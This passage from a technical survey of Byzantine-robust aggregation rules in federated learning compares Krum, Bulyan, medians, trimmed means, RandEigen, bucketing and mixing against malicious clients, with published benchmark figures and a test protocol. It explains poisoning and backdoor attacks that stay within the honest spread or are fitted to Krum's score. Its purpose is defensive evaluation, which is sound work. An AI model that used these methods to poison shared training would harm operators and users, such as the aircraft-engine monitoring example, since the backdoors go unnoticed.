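The median and trimmed mean can work even where the theorem gives no guarantee. Yin and colleagues trained a logistic regression model with thousands of parameters on MNIST, using 40 clients. Two of the clients replaced every label y with 9 − y. Accuracy under plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, while the median kept it at 87.2% and the trimmed mean at 86.9%. This was a mild attack with false data, though, and the attackers didn't adapt it to the aggregation rule.

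### Small errors in a million coordinates

If an aggregation rule is off by e in each of d coordinates, its total error has length e√d. Suppose honest values in every coordinate follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and 20 of 100 clients send high values everywhere. The median then has 50 of the 80 honest values below it, which puts it about 0.32σ above the honest mean. This shift is small in a single parameter, but with 1,663,370 parameters √d is about 1,290, so the total error is about 410σ.

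An error of 410σ is small compared with the spread of honest updates but large compared with the error in their average. A single honest update is about 1,290σ from the mean, roughly three times as far. The robustness coefficient of Bareilles and colleagues measures error against this distance, which is why it need not grow with d. However, averaging cancels most of the honest noise, so the mean of the 80 honest updates misses the true gradient by only about 144σ. The malicious clients also push in one direction, and an honest update typically strays by only about σ along any one direction fixed in advance.

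Zhu and colleagues find the same factor in the bounds of Yin and colleagues, who measure noise by its total length. That length is σ√d if every coordinate has noise σ, so the dependence on d is easy to overlook. In terms of σ, the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean and geometric median is at least of order √(εd)·σ, where ε = f/n. The best possible rule has an error of order √ε·σ from the malicious clients, plus the sampling error that every rule has.

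### Estimators that look for the worst direction

Newer estimators avoid the factor √d by examining all the coordinates together. The best-known is filtering, which Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, describe as follows:

1. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most, which is the dominant eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
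2. It measures how far each update lies from the mean along that direction.
3. It removes each update with a probability proportional to this distance. The farthest one always goes.
4. It repeats these steps until the largest variance falls below a threshold, and averages what is left.

Malicious clients cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance. If a share ε of the clients is malicious, moving the mean by δ requires their updates to be about δ/ε from the honest mean on average, which adds about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. Moving the mean by 410σ with a fifth of the clients would add about 840,000σ², even though the shift in each coordinate is tiny.

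The difficulty is the memory and computation required. A covariance matrix has d² entries, about 2.8 trillion for the image classifier, which take up 11 terabytes at four bytes each. Zhu and colleagues give a running time that grows as d³ for filtering and as d⁴ for a related method called no-regret.

Practical versions therefore cut the updates into chunks of 1,000 coordinates and filter each chunk separately. This brings back the original problem, because errors add up across chunks as they do across coordinates. The HiDRA attack exploits both the chunks and the fixed threshold.

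Lee and colleagues propose an estimator, RandEigen, that needs neither. It uses a random projection to shorten each update from d numbers to about 100 ln d, or about 1,250 for a model with 262,144 parameters. The projection roughly preserves the distances between updates. RandEigen then looks for the dominant direction among the shortened updates, and one of its rules is to stop when the largest variance no longer changes. They tested it on an MNIST classifier of about that size with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious in the HiDRA runs. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 94.5% accuracy.

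| Rule | Seconds per round without an attack | Accuracy under HiDRA |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | under 0.01 | 10.0% |
| Filtering in chunks | 37.7 | 9.8% |
| No-regret in chunks | 36.2 | 10.0% |
| RandEigen | 2.5 | 93.4% |

An accuracy of 10% is what guessing among ten digits would achieve.

RandEigen's experiments are more convincing than its theorem. The proof covers at most one malicious client in twelve (8 out of 100), while in the experiments RandEigen withstood up to about a third. The proven limit on the error has no explicit factor of d, but it is very loose. It is √20·(2/ε + 2) times the largest spread of the honest updates in any direction, which is about 116 times the spread for ε = 1/12 and more for smaller ε.

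The spread also depends on d when a round has fewer clients than parameters. With 80 honest updates and 1,663,370 coordinates, random noise alone produces a spread of about 145σ in some direction. Even a perfect filter would return the mean of the honest updates, which misses the true gradient by about 144σ. In the earlier example with 100 clients, the possible gain over the median is therefore a factor of about three, not 1,290. The full factor of √d appears only when clients outnumber parameters.

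Having few clients does make the computation easier. The server can subtract the mean from every update, then compute the n × n matrix of inner products between the results. This matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, up to scaling, and also yields the dominant direction. This takes about as much work as computing Krum's distances.

Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, applied RandEigen to language models of up to 410 million parameters, fine-tuned by 30 clients. The filter's targets were honest clients whose training text contained a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that the server was meant to keep out of the model. When the other clients trained on ordinary web text, at most 10% of the watermarked updates got past the filter. When every client trained on machine-generated text,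 about 60% of the watermarked updates got past if the watermark left the distribution of the text unchanged. In the main tests, the model's loss was at most 0.34% higher than under plain averaging. But even when the other clients trained on web text, about half of the clients that the filter removed had no watermark, so removal by such a filter is not evidence that a client is malicious.

### One large error in a million coordinates

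Distance rules such as Krum have the opposite weakness and can miss a large change to a single coordinate. Suppose updates have d = 1,000,000 coordinates and the noise in each honest coordinate has standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2,000,000σ². If a malicious client takes an honest update and adds 50σ to one coordinate, its squared distance to the others rises by about 2,500σ², or 0.125%. Squared distances between honest pairs already vary by more than that, with a standard deviation of about 2,800σ² if the noise is normal.

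An attacker with a good estimate of the honest mean can shift one coordinate much further. If it sends that estimate in all the other coordinates, its update adds no noise there, so it can shift the remaining coordinate by almost 1,000σ and still be closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. In general, the attacker can shift one coordinate by about √d times its ordinary spread.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) uses this kind of attack to argue that a proof of convergence is not enough. A neural network's loss has many points where the gradient vanishes, and some of them are bad models. An attacker who controls a single weight for a few rounds may be able to steer training towards one of those points, where it would still converge as proven.

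### Bulyan

A coordinate-wise rule would throw out a value 1,000σ from the rest immediately. Bulyan, which the same 2018 paper introduced, therefore selects updates with Krum and then filters the coordinates of the selected updates. In the version that Guerraoui and colleagues describe, the server does the following:

1. It runs Krum, sets the selected update aside, and runs Krum again on the others, until it has selected n − 2f − 2 updates.
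2. In each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f − 2 values closest to that median.

With n = 100 and f = 20, Krum selects 58 updates, and each coordinate of the result is an average of 18 values. If the update with the 1,000σ shift is among the 58, the server drops the shifted value but may keep the same client's values in other coordinates. The server can keep a malicious value only if some honest value among the 58 lies at least as far from the median.

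Bulyan's two steps together require n to be at least 4f + 3. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 updates to choose from in every run, including the last, so the server must stop when 2f + 2 are left, having selected n − 2f − 2. All f malicious updates may be among those selected, and the median is safe only if the honest ones outnumber them. The server must therefore select at least 2f + 1 updates, and n − 2f − 2 ≥ 2f + 1 gives n ≥ 4f + 3. When n is exactly 4f + 3, only one value per coordinate remains to average, and Bulyan returns the median of the selected updates.

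This condition is strict, allowing at most f = 24 with one hundred clients and f = 1 with ten hospitals. The example with seven updates and f = 2 would need eleven clients, and the earlier sample of 26 clients with f = 11 does not meet the condition.

In return, Bulyan reduces how far an attacker can shift any one coordinate, from about √d times the ordinary spread to about the ordinary spread. The running time remains O(n²d) if the server computes the pairwise distances once and reuses them. Guerraoui and colleagues assume the same noise condition for Bulyan as for Krum, so clients need equally large batches.

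Bulyan does not prevent small errors from adding up over many coordinates. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes how colluding clients can shift their updates slightly and get past both Krum and the trimmed mean. It concludes that the same shifts also get past Bulyan because Bulyan combines those two methods.

### The rules side by side

When the server can see the updates and the clients' data are similar, the reasonable choice that takes the least computation is the trimmed mean if the operator can estimate f, and the median otherwise. Bulyan suits large rounds with few malicious clients, where a single corrupted weight is a serious concern and the server has enough computing power to calculate the pairwise distances. The table omits constant factors from the running times.

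| Rule | What it compares | Condition on f (largest f for n = 100) | Running time | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | distances between whole updates | n > 2f + 2 (48) | n²d | a large change in one coordinate; keeps only one noisy update |
| Multi-Krum | distances between whole updates | n > 2f + 2 (48) | n²d | a large change in one coordinate; can drop unusual honest clients |
| Geometric median | distances to a central point | n > 2f (49) | nd, times a logarithmic factor for accuracy | small shifts add up over coordinates |
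| Coordinate-wise median | values within each coordinate | n > 2f (49) | nd | small shifts add up over coordinates; biased if honest values are skewed |
| Trimmed mean | values within each coordinate | n > 2f (49) | nd log n | small shifts add up over coordinates; fails if f is too low |
| Bulyan | distances, then values within each coordinate | n ≥ 4f + 3 (24) | n²d | small shifts by colluding clients; needs many clients |
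| RandEigen | positions along the direction of greatest variance | f ≤ n/12 in the proof (8); about n/3 in tests | nd log d | loose guarantee; removes honest outliers |

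## Malicious updates that stay within the honest spread

An operator tests an aggregation rule by training the model while some clients attack it and comparing the result with a run without attacks. The outcome depends heavily on which attack is used. The easiest attacks to program reverse the sign of an update, replace it with random noise or multiply it by a large constant. Krum handles most of these well because they produce updates far from the honest ones, which is the situation its guarantee covers. An attacker who knows which rule the server runs will send updates closer to the honest ones.

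*A Little Is Enough* describes an attack of this kind. The colluding clients first train honestly and use their own results to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values in each coordinate. They then all send the same update, with μ + zσ in every coordinate, where z is a small number such as 1. They don't need to see the honest clients' updates, although most robustness proofs allow the attacker to see them all.

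Honest clients often deviate from the mean by 1σ in a given coordinate, so a malicious value that far away doesn't look suspicious on its own. Honest deviations mostly cancel when averaged, but the colluders all shift their values in the same direction and can do so in every round.

### How the colluders shift a median

*A Little Is Enough* gives an example with 50 clients, 24 of them malicious. Suppose the colluders all send the value v in some coordinate, and two honest clients send more than v. Then 26 of the 50 values are at or above v, and the median is v. The colluders therefore want the largest v that two honest clients are likely to exceed. Two out of 50 is 4%, and 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so z = 1.75.

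In general, f colluders need s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f honest values beyond their own, and they choose the largest z for which

Φ(z) < (n − s)/n,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

This formula sets z slightly too high, because only 26 of the 50 clients are honest and on average only one of them exceeds μ + 1.75σ. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, has a version that uses the share among the n − f honest clients instead, which gives z = 1.43 for the same example.

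### How the colluders win Krum's selection

Krum tends to select a malicious update that adds no noise, because such an update can be closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. If honest updates have independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, a malicious update shifted by zσ from their mean in every coordinate has a squared distance of about (1 + z²)dσ² to an honest update. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ², so the malicious update is closer when z is below 1.

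Malicious clients can extend this limit by colluding to send identical updates, which are at distance zero from each other. With 51 clients, 10 of them malicious, and f = 10, Krum adds up 39 distances for each update. For a malicious update, nine of these are zero and 30 are to honest updates. At z = 1 its score is about 60dσ², against 78dσ² for an honest update, so Krum selects it. By this estimate, Krum selects a malicious update up to z ≈ 1.26.

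Bulyan runs Krum before it filters coordinates, so Krum may select all the colluders' updates. If it does, they make up a larger share of the selected updates than of the original ones.

### The 2019 results

*A Little Is Enough* tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. There were 51 clients, about 20% of them malicious, and z was 1. The drops in accuracy must be relative, because the model was only 59.6% accurate without an attack. The second column below is an estimate for 10 colluders, assuming that honest values are normally distributed and that all the colluders pass the Krum stage of Bulyan.

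| Rule | Estimated shift per coordinate | Relative drop in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.0σ | 66% | 20% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 52% | 29% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | 33% |
| Plain averaging | 0.2σ | 28% | 43% |

Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the attack. A fifth of the clients shifted their updates by 1σ, so the average moved by 0.2σ. Krum selected a malicious update, so the full 1σ shift reached the model. In a separate run with no defence, all the clients shifted their parameters by 1σ, and accuracy fell to 20.9%, almost the same as under Krum.

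Averaging is still not a usable defence, since a single client can set the average to any value. The colluders also don't need to know which rule the server runs. *A Little Is Enough* points out that one colluder can send a huge vector in case the server averages, while the others send the small shift in case it doesn't.

The paper also adapts the attack to backdoors. The colluders train a backdoored model but keep every coordinate within zσ of the honest mean. With 12 malicious clients out of 51 and z = 0.2, a pattern of bright pixels in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image triggered the attacker's label in 95.1% of cases under Krum, 84.3% under Bulyan and 80.7% under the trimmed mean. Under averaging, it did so in 7.3% of cases. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 52% and 56% under the three robust rules, which an operator training a new model might not notice.

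Averaging's good result depended on the attacker's settings. When the colluders in an MNIST experiment raised z to 1 and gave the backdoor more weight in training, the backdoor worked 100% of the time under averaging, and the model still reached 95.6% accuracy on ordinary digits.

### The formula against the experiments

With 51 clients, 12 of them colluding, the colluders need 14 honest values beyond their own. The formula in *A Little Is Enough* then gives z ≈ 0.6, and the version from Zhang and colleagues gives 0.36. But the MNIST experiment with these client counts used z = 1.5. *A Little Is Enough* presents 1.5 as leaving a safety margin below 1.75, although 1.75 is the value for 24 colluders among 50 clients.

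The colluders' value of 1.5σ does not become the median, because only two or three of the 39 honest values lie above it. The twelve colluders still raise the median to about 0.4σ, because adding values near the top of the list moves its middle upwards. A value of 10²⁰ would raise it just as far, since the median depends only on the order of the values. The ordinary trimmed mean never falls when a malicious value rises, so a huge value does at least as much damage to it as a moderate one.

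Staying within the spread makes an attack more effective against other rules. The trimmed mean in these experiments was a variant that averages the n − 2f values closest to the median. In the CIFAR-10 example, colluders at 1σ move it by about 0.5σ, while colluders who send huge values move it by only about 0.2σ because the rule drops those values. Krum drops huge values too, so tests with such crude attacks overstate the robustness of Krum and this variant in particular. A crude attack can be a fair test of the median or the ordinary trimmed mean if all the malicious values err in the harmful direction.

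The estimate for Krum doesn't fit every result either. The estimated limit for the MNIST experiment is z ≈ 1.36, but *A Little Is Enough* reports that Krum selected the malicious updates at 1.5. Real honest updates evidently don't behave like independent noise. The backdoor results are less affected by the choice of z, because their z of 0.2 is below even the stricter limit of 0.36.

These experiments used small, old networks, with about 80,000 parameters for MNIST and about a million for CIFAR-10. The 59.6% accuracy is far below the baseline in later studies of federated learning. The 2019 percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but later experiments have confirmed that small, well-chosen shifts get past robust rules.

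### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and both even and uneven data, 2,040 settings in total. Eight of the attacks are meant to lower accuracy. The other seven are meant to make the model give a particular wrong answer, mostly through a backdoor. The table gives averages for CIFAR-10, where a much larger network reached about 71% accuracy without an attack.

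| Defence | Accuracy under the eight accuracy attacks | Success of the seven targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 60.2% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 64.6% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 63.0% | 11.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 61.8% | 62.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| Geometric median | 66.8% | 51.7% |
| DnC | 69.8% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 72.0% | 46.3% |

Much like the filtering described earlier, DnC removes updates that stand out along the direction of greatest variance, but it uses only a random subset of coordinates. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction.

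No defence in the table is best at both preserving accuracy and blocking targeted attacks. The median preserved accuracy better than Krum but let through more than half of the targeted attacks, so an operator who measured only accuracy would have chosen the median and missed the backdoors. On MNIST, plain averaging had a higher average accuracy (62.4%) than Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan or the trimmed mean, which were all between 56% and 60%.

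Crude attacks did surprisingly well in this benchmark. On CIFAR-10, random noise reduced the average accuracy across defences to 50.3% and reversed signs reduced it to 54.2%, while the attack from *A Little Is Enough* barely reduced it, to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the strength of the crude attacks to defences that look for outliers without a robust statistic to compare them with. They attribute the weakness of the *A Little Is Enough* attack on CIFAR-10 to the small z that its formula produces, which in their version is only about 0.16 for 4 malicious clients out of 20. On MNIST the same attack was among the strongest, reducing average accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6%.

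A defence can look strong because the tester made the attack too weak. Averaging results over many attacks also hides how the defence performs against the attack that works best against it, which is the one an attacker will use.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of malicious clients on MNIST, from 5 to 24 out of 50. Over that range Krum's average accuracy fell by about 35%, while DnC and FLTrust lost about 1%. Krum requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious ones, so with 24 malicious clients it needs at least 51 in total.

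### A backdoor fitted to Krum's score

None of the seven targeted attacks in the benchmark optimised its update for Krum's score, so Krum's 9% may overstate its protection against backdoors. *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) tests an attack that does. The attacker knows that the server runs Krum but sees no honest updates. It trains several clean models on its own data to estimate where the honest updates will lie, then trains the backdoor so that the malicious update lies among them.

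They simulated 100 clients. Ten took part in each round, and three of those ten were malicious. Krum's guarantee requires at least nine clients when f = 3, so it covers this setup. They compared three versions of a backdoor attack: one that simply scales up the update, one that Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed in 2018 to keep the update's length and direction inconspicuous, and the new one.

| Rule | Scaled-up backdoor | Inconspicuous backdoor (2018) | Backdoor fitted to Krum |
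|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.5% | 100% | 95.6% |
| Krum | 7.9% | 76.0% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 5.4% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Krum and Multi-Krum stopped more than 90% of scaled-up backdoor attempts but almost none of the fitted ones, so testing only the scaled-up attack would overstate their protection. Under the fitted attack, accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 91.8% with Krum and 93.1% with Multi-Krum. Krum did worse than plain averaging against this attack because it applied the malicious update without averaging it with honest ones.

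The result is consistent with Krum's guarantee that a selected malicious update must lie near honest ones, because the attack meets that condition while adding the backdoor. The test favours the attacker in one respect, since three out of ten clients are malicious in every round. With random sampling, about 30% of the client population would have to be compromised to reach that proportion.

### Attackers who never communicate

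Attackers who collude on a shared update must coordinate, which is difficult across thousands of phones. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) examines whether they can attack without coordinating. Each malicious client uses only its own data and the successive versions of the shared model, which the server sends to every client. The client estimates from the changes between rounds how far an update can stray without standing out, then shifts its honest update by that distance in a harmful direction.

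They tested this on six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious, and measured accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, where accuracy without an attack was between 80% and 87%.

| Rule | Attack from *A Little Is Enough* | Attack without coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 38.9 | 76.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 38.6 | 51.2 |
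| Multi-Krum | 22.4 | 21.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 18.8 | 26.1 |
| FLTrust | 8.7 | 8.8 |

Attackers who did not communicate did as much damage as colluders, or more. Plain averaging also lost its 2019 advantage. Under the older attack it did no better than the trimmed mean, and under the new one its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. The 2019 ranking of rules therefore does not carry over to other networks and settings.

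Only FLTrust held up on every dataset, losing 1.8 to 8.8 points under the uncoordinated attack. Mouri and colleagues object that it breaks a basic principle of federated learning, that the server holds no client data. An operator with suitable public data, or with volunteers who agree to share theirs, may find this acceptable. But a clean dataset that doesn't resemble the clients' data would give the server a poor reference.

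A fifth of the clients is also a large share, equal to 200,000 compromised devices in a population of a million phones. Mouri and colleagues argue that malware could reach that many because the infected devices would not need a central controller, but they have not shown such an infection in practice.

### A backdoor in aircraft-engine monitoring

In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested the rules on a task where a backdoor could lead to deaths. Their model uses sensor readings to estimate how many more flight cycles an engine will last and whether it is close to failure. Four simulated airlines train the model on NASA's simulated engine data. One airline is malicious and plants a backdoor that makes the model classify a failing engine as healthy whenever a particular temperature reading is unusually low.

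Over five runs with different random seeds, the backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time under plain averaging, 49.8% under the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, and 6.4% under Krum. The median and trimmed mean give identical results here because, with four clients, both average the two middle values. Under plain averaging, the typical error on ordinary data was 16.9 cycles with the backdoor and 16.6 without an attack, a difference well within the variation between runs, so monitoring the error would not have revealed the backdoor.

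Four clients are too few for Krum's guarantee, which requires at least five when there is one attacker (f = 1), as Mitra and colleagues point out. When they repeated the experiment with six clients, the backdoor succeeded 45.8% of the time under averaging and 3.4% under Krum. With four clients and more varied flight conditions, the figures were 99.9% and 16.1%.

However, the malicious airline trained on its false data in the ordinary way and sent the result, without trying to get past Krum. Given the results of Subramanian and colleagues, the 6.4% is not a valid estimate of how well Krum would work against a determined attacker. Mitra and colleagues also expect that an attacker who adapts to Krum would probably get past it.

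They also tested Krum with f set too low. Two of the four airlines reversed their updates and multiplied them by ten, while the server kept f = 1. The error rose to 84 cycles under averaging and both coordinate-wise rules, but only to an average of 24 under Krum. Krum's lower error depends on the two attackers sending different updates. With four clients and f = 1, Krum scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbour, so two attackers who send identical updates both score zero, and Krum selects one of them. With six clients and two attackers, Krum's error was about 21 cycles whether the server set f to 1 or 2.

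The spread between runs is as important as the averages. The 95% confidence interval for the 6.4% figure is 0 to 19%. When a single attacker used cruder methods, Krum's error was near 19 cycles in four of the five runs. In the other it was about 41, because Krum selected an honest airline whose update suited the other airlines' engines poorly. Any one of these runs alone would have given a misleading picture of Krum.

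### A test protocol

An operator who can see individual updates can test an aggregation rule in simulation before deploying it, using a realistic number of clients and dividing the data among them roughly as it would be in practice.

1. Train without any malicious clients, once with plain averaging and once with the candidate rule set to the planned f. The difference is the price of the defence when nobody attacks. In the aircraft study, Krum raised the error from 16.6 to 18.7 cycles.
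2. Attack with reversed signs, random noise and huge vectors. These runs take little effort, expose mistakes in the code and, as the benchmark shows, still break some defences.
3. Attack with small shifts at several values of z, for example from 0.2 to 1.5, instead of relying on a formula. Have the colluders send identical updates.
4. Attack with an update that the tester has optimised against the exact rule. Assume that the attacker knows the rule and the value of f, since either may leak or be easy to guess.
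5. In every run, measure accuracy on ordinary inputs and, separately, how often the backdoor works on inputs that contain its trigger. Average both over the last tenth of the rounds. The best round, which *A Little Is Enough* and Mitra and colleagues report, can make a defence look better than the model that the operator would actually ship.
6. Keep f fixed and change the true number of malicious clients. For 100 clients and f = 7, the tester might use 0, 3, 7 and 10. Ten exceeds what the rule can tolerate, and the run shows whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses.
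7. Repeat each setting with at least five random seeds, which should change the initial model, the division of the data and the choice of malicious clients. Report the worst run along with the mean and the spread.

The operator should judge the rule by its worst result among the attacks that are realistic for the system. For example, a consortium with one compromised member out of ten can ignore the results for colluding attackers, but not those for a backdoor tailored to the rule. A low backdoor rate applies only to the triggers tested. The server cannot try every trigger an attacker might choose, so a rule that passes all seven steps may still let through a backdoor with an untested trigger.

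## When honest updates differ: uneven data, sampling noise and privacy noise

Every rule so far treats distance from the other updates as a sign of malice. Honest updates can also lie far apart because clients hold different data, compute gradients on small random samples, or add noise to protect their privacy. The server receives only the vectors, so it cannot tell whether an update differs from the rest for one of these reasons or because of an attack.

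### How a rule discards honest clients

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and two of them treat mostly children. For one parameter, the eight general hospitals send 1 and the two children's hospitals send −3. Nobody is malicious, but the server plans for f = 2 malicious clients. The mean is 0.2, while the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum with m = 8 all return 1. The children's hospitals have no influence on this parameter, and the result would be the same if they sent −300. According to *ProDiGy* (2025), which proposes a robust rule, severe differences of this kind can degrade the model even without malicious clients.

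The group that loses its influence can also be large. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which clients split almost evenly between 1 and −1. With 60 clients, 31 sending 1 and 29 sending −1, the mean is 0.03, but the median, the geometric median and Krum with f = 6 all return 1. Larger batches don't help, because the clients would still disagree if each used all of its data.

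Karimireddy and colleagues also trained a digit classifier on MNIST with 20 honest clients, making each digit rarer than the one before. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. They interpret accuracy below 90% as a sign that the model has learned only the two or three most common digits. When the clients' data were similar, all three rules scored above 97%.

### What the rules cost without an attack

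Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, uneven data and no attack. Each client held about 50 images.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| DnC | 86.1% |
| Geometric median | 84.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum loses almost 40 points because it applies only one client's update. In a round with 50 such clients, averaging uses 2,500 images, while Krum uses 50. Let V be the average squared distance of the updates from their mean. A random update has an expected squared error of V, while the average of 40 random updates from the 50 has an expected squared error of V/196. This is why Multi-Krum, which averages many updates, stays close to plain averaging.

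Krum favours clients whose data resemble those of many others, so the same kinds of images can go unused round after round.

The trimmed mean's tie with averaging may not hold for an operator who needs a large f. The two rules are identical when f = 0, but the trimmed mean discards more honest values as f grows. The loss also depends on how uneven the data are. The median lost 2.4 points here but 18 in the MNIST test.

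Overall accuracy can hide the damage. If a class makes up 1% of the test images, a model that never recognises it loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. An operator should also measure accuracy separately for each important group of clients, such as the children's hospitals.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues propose making the updates more alike before applying a rule. Their method, bucketing, works as follows in each round:

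1. The server shuffles the n updates at random.
2. It divides them into groups of s.
3. It averages the updates in each group.
4. It applies the robust rule to the group averages.

With n = 60, f = 6 and s = 2, the rule receives 30 averages instead of 60 updates. Averaging two updates halves the variance, so the typical distance between honest averages falls by about 29%. But one malicious client contaminates its whole group, so if the six malicious clients land in different groups, the contaminated share rises from 10% to 20% (6 of 30). This worst case occurs in 76% of random divisions, so the operator has to run the rule with n = 30 and f still set to 6.

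Larger groups reduce the variance further but increase the share of averages that malicious updates can contaminate. Groups of three would produce 20 averages, of which up to six could be contaminated. Groups of five would produce only 12, so six contaminated averages would be half the total, which no rule can handle.

Bucketing fixes the problem in the example with 31 clients at 1 and 29 at −1. About half of the 30 pairs contain one client of each kind and average to 0, so the median is almost always 0, close to the true mean of 0.03. The server draws new pairs every round, so the clients that lose influence change.

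Karimireddy and colleagues tested groups of two in the MNIST experiment without attackers and in another experiment with 25 clients, five of them malicious. The malicious clients all copied one honest client's update, which gave that client's data too much weight. No filter can recognise such a copy as malicious, because it is identical to an honest update.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, with bucketing | Copying attack | Copying attack, with bucketing |
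|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Centred clipping keeps every update but limits its distance from a reference point to a fixed maximum before averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use. However, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is equivalent to Huber aggregation and that large malicious updates bias both. In the paper's MNIST test with five malicious clients out of 20, accuracy under Huber aggregation fell to 9.8% when the attackers reversed their updates.

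Bucketing also depends on chance. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that in some rounds the random groups may not reduce the differences between updates, which attackers can exploit.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues replace the random groups with groups of similar updates:

1. The server computes the distance between every pair of updates.
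2. For each update, it finds the n − f nearest updates, counting the update itself.
3. It replaces the update with the average of those n − f.
4. It applies the robust rule to the n mixed vectors.

In the example with 60 clients and f = 6, each client's group has 54 members. A client that sent 1 gets the average of 31 ones and 23 minus ones, which is 0.15. A client that sent −1 gets −0.07. The median of the mixed vectors is 0.15, compared with a true mean of 0.03 and a median of 1 before mixing. Mixing still produces 60 vectors and involves no randomness.

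If a rule has a robustness coefficient of at most κ, Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing followed by the rule has a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

This limit approaches zero as the malicious share does, unlike the limits for Krum and the geometric median alone. For n = 100, mixing lowers Krum's limit from 6.3 to 4.4 when f = 7, but raises it from 7.8 to 17.5 when f = 20. It lowers the limit only up to f = 9. Because this is an upper limit, mixing may still help in practice when f is higher.

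Allouah and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven data. The table gives each method's highest accuracy during training under the most damaging of five attacks. Without an attack, averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
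| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing gave every rule its best worst-case result, but not its best result against every attack. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. The test was also difficult for bucketing because pairing 17 clients gives nine groups, and four malicious clients can contaminate four of them.

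Mixing takes about n²d operations, the same order as Krum. *A Weighted Loss Approach* describes this as too computationally demanding for large-scale training. It is practical for a consortium of 20 members, but much harder to justify in a round with 5,000 phones.

Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with 20 clients on MNIST, varying the share of the training data that they sorted by label before handing it out. With half of the data sorted, the rules with bucketing failed once there were more than four malicious clients, while the same rules without it tolerated at least six. Bucketing is expected to fail at that point because five malicious clients can contaminate half of the ten pairs. Mixing kept accuracy high even with nine malicious clients.

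With 30% of clients malicious, mixing helped most rules when no more than 60% of the data were sorted, but those rules failed when more than 80% were. At that level, the honest updates were so far apart that the nearest n − f updates often included malicious ones.

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that averages only the updates within a certain radius of a centre, then repeats this from the new centre. With six malicious clients and 70% of the data sorted, its accuracy was at least 92.1% under each of six attacks. Each of the other six rules, run without bucketing or mixing, fell to about 10% under at least one attack. But no attack was tailored to the new rule, and Wang and colleagues deliberately made the malicious updates in one attack large, which favours a rule that discards distant updates. The new rule would also discard the two children's hospitals' updates, because it estimates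 the radius from medians that the other eight hospitals determine.

### Client momentum

Bucketing and mixing combine updates from different clients. Client momentum combines gradients from the same client over time, which reduces the noise from small batches. In round t, each honest client does the following:

1. It computes a gradient gₜ on a random batch of its data.
2. It updates its running average, mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ, where β is a number such as 0.9.
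3. It sends mₜ instead of gₜ, and the server applies the robust rule to these averages.

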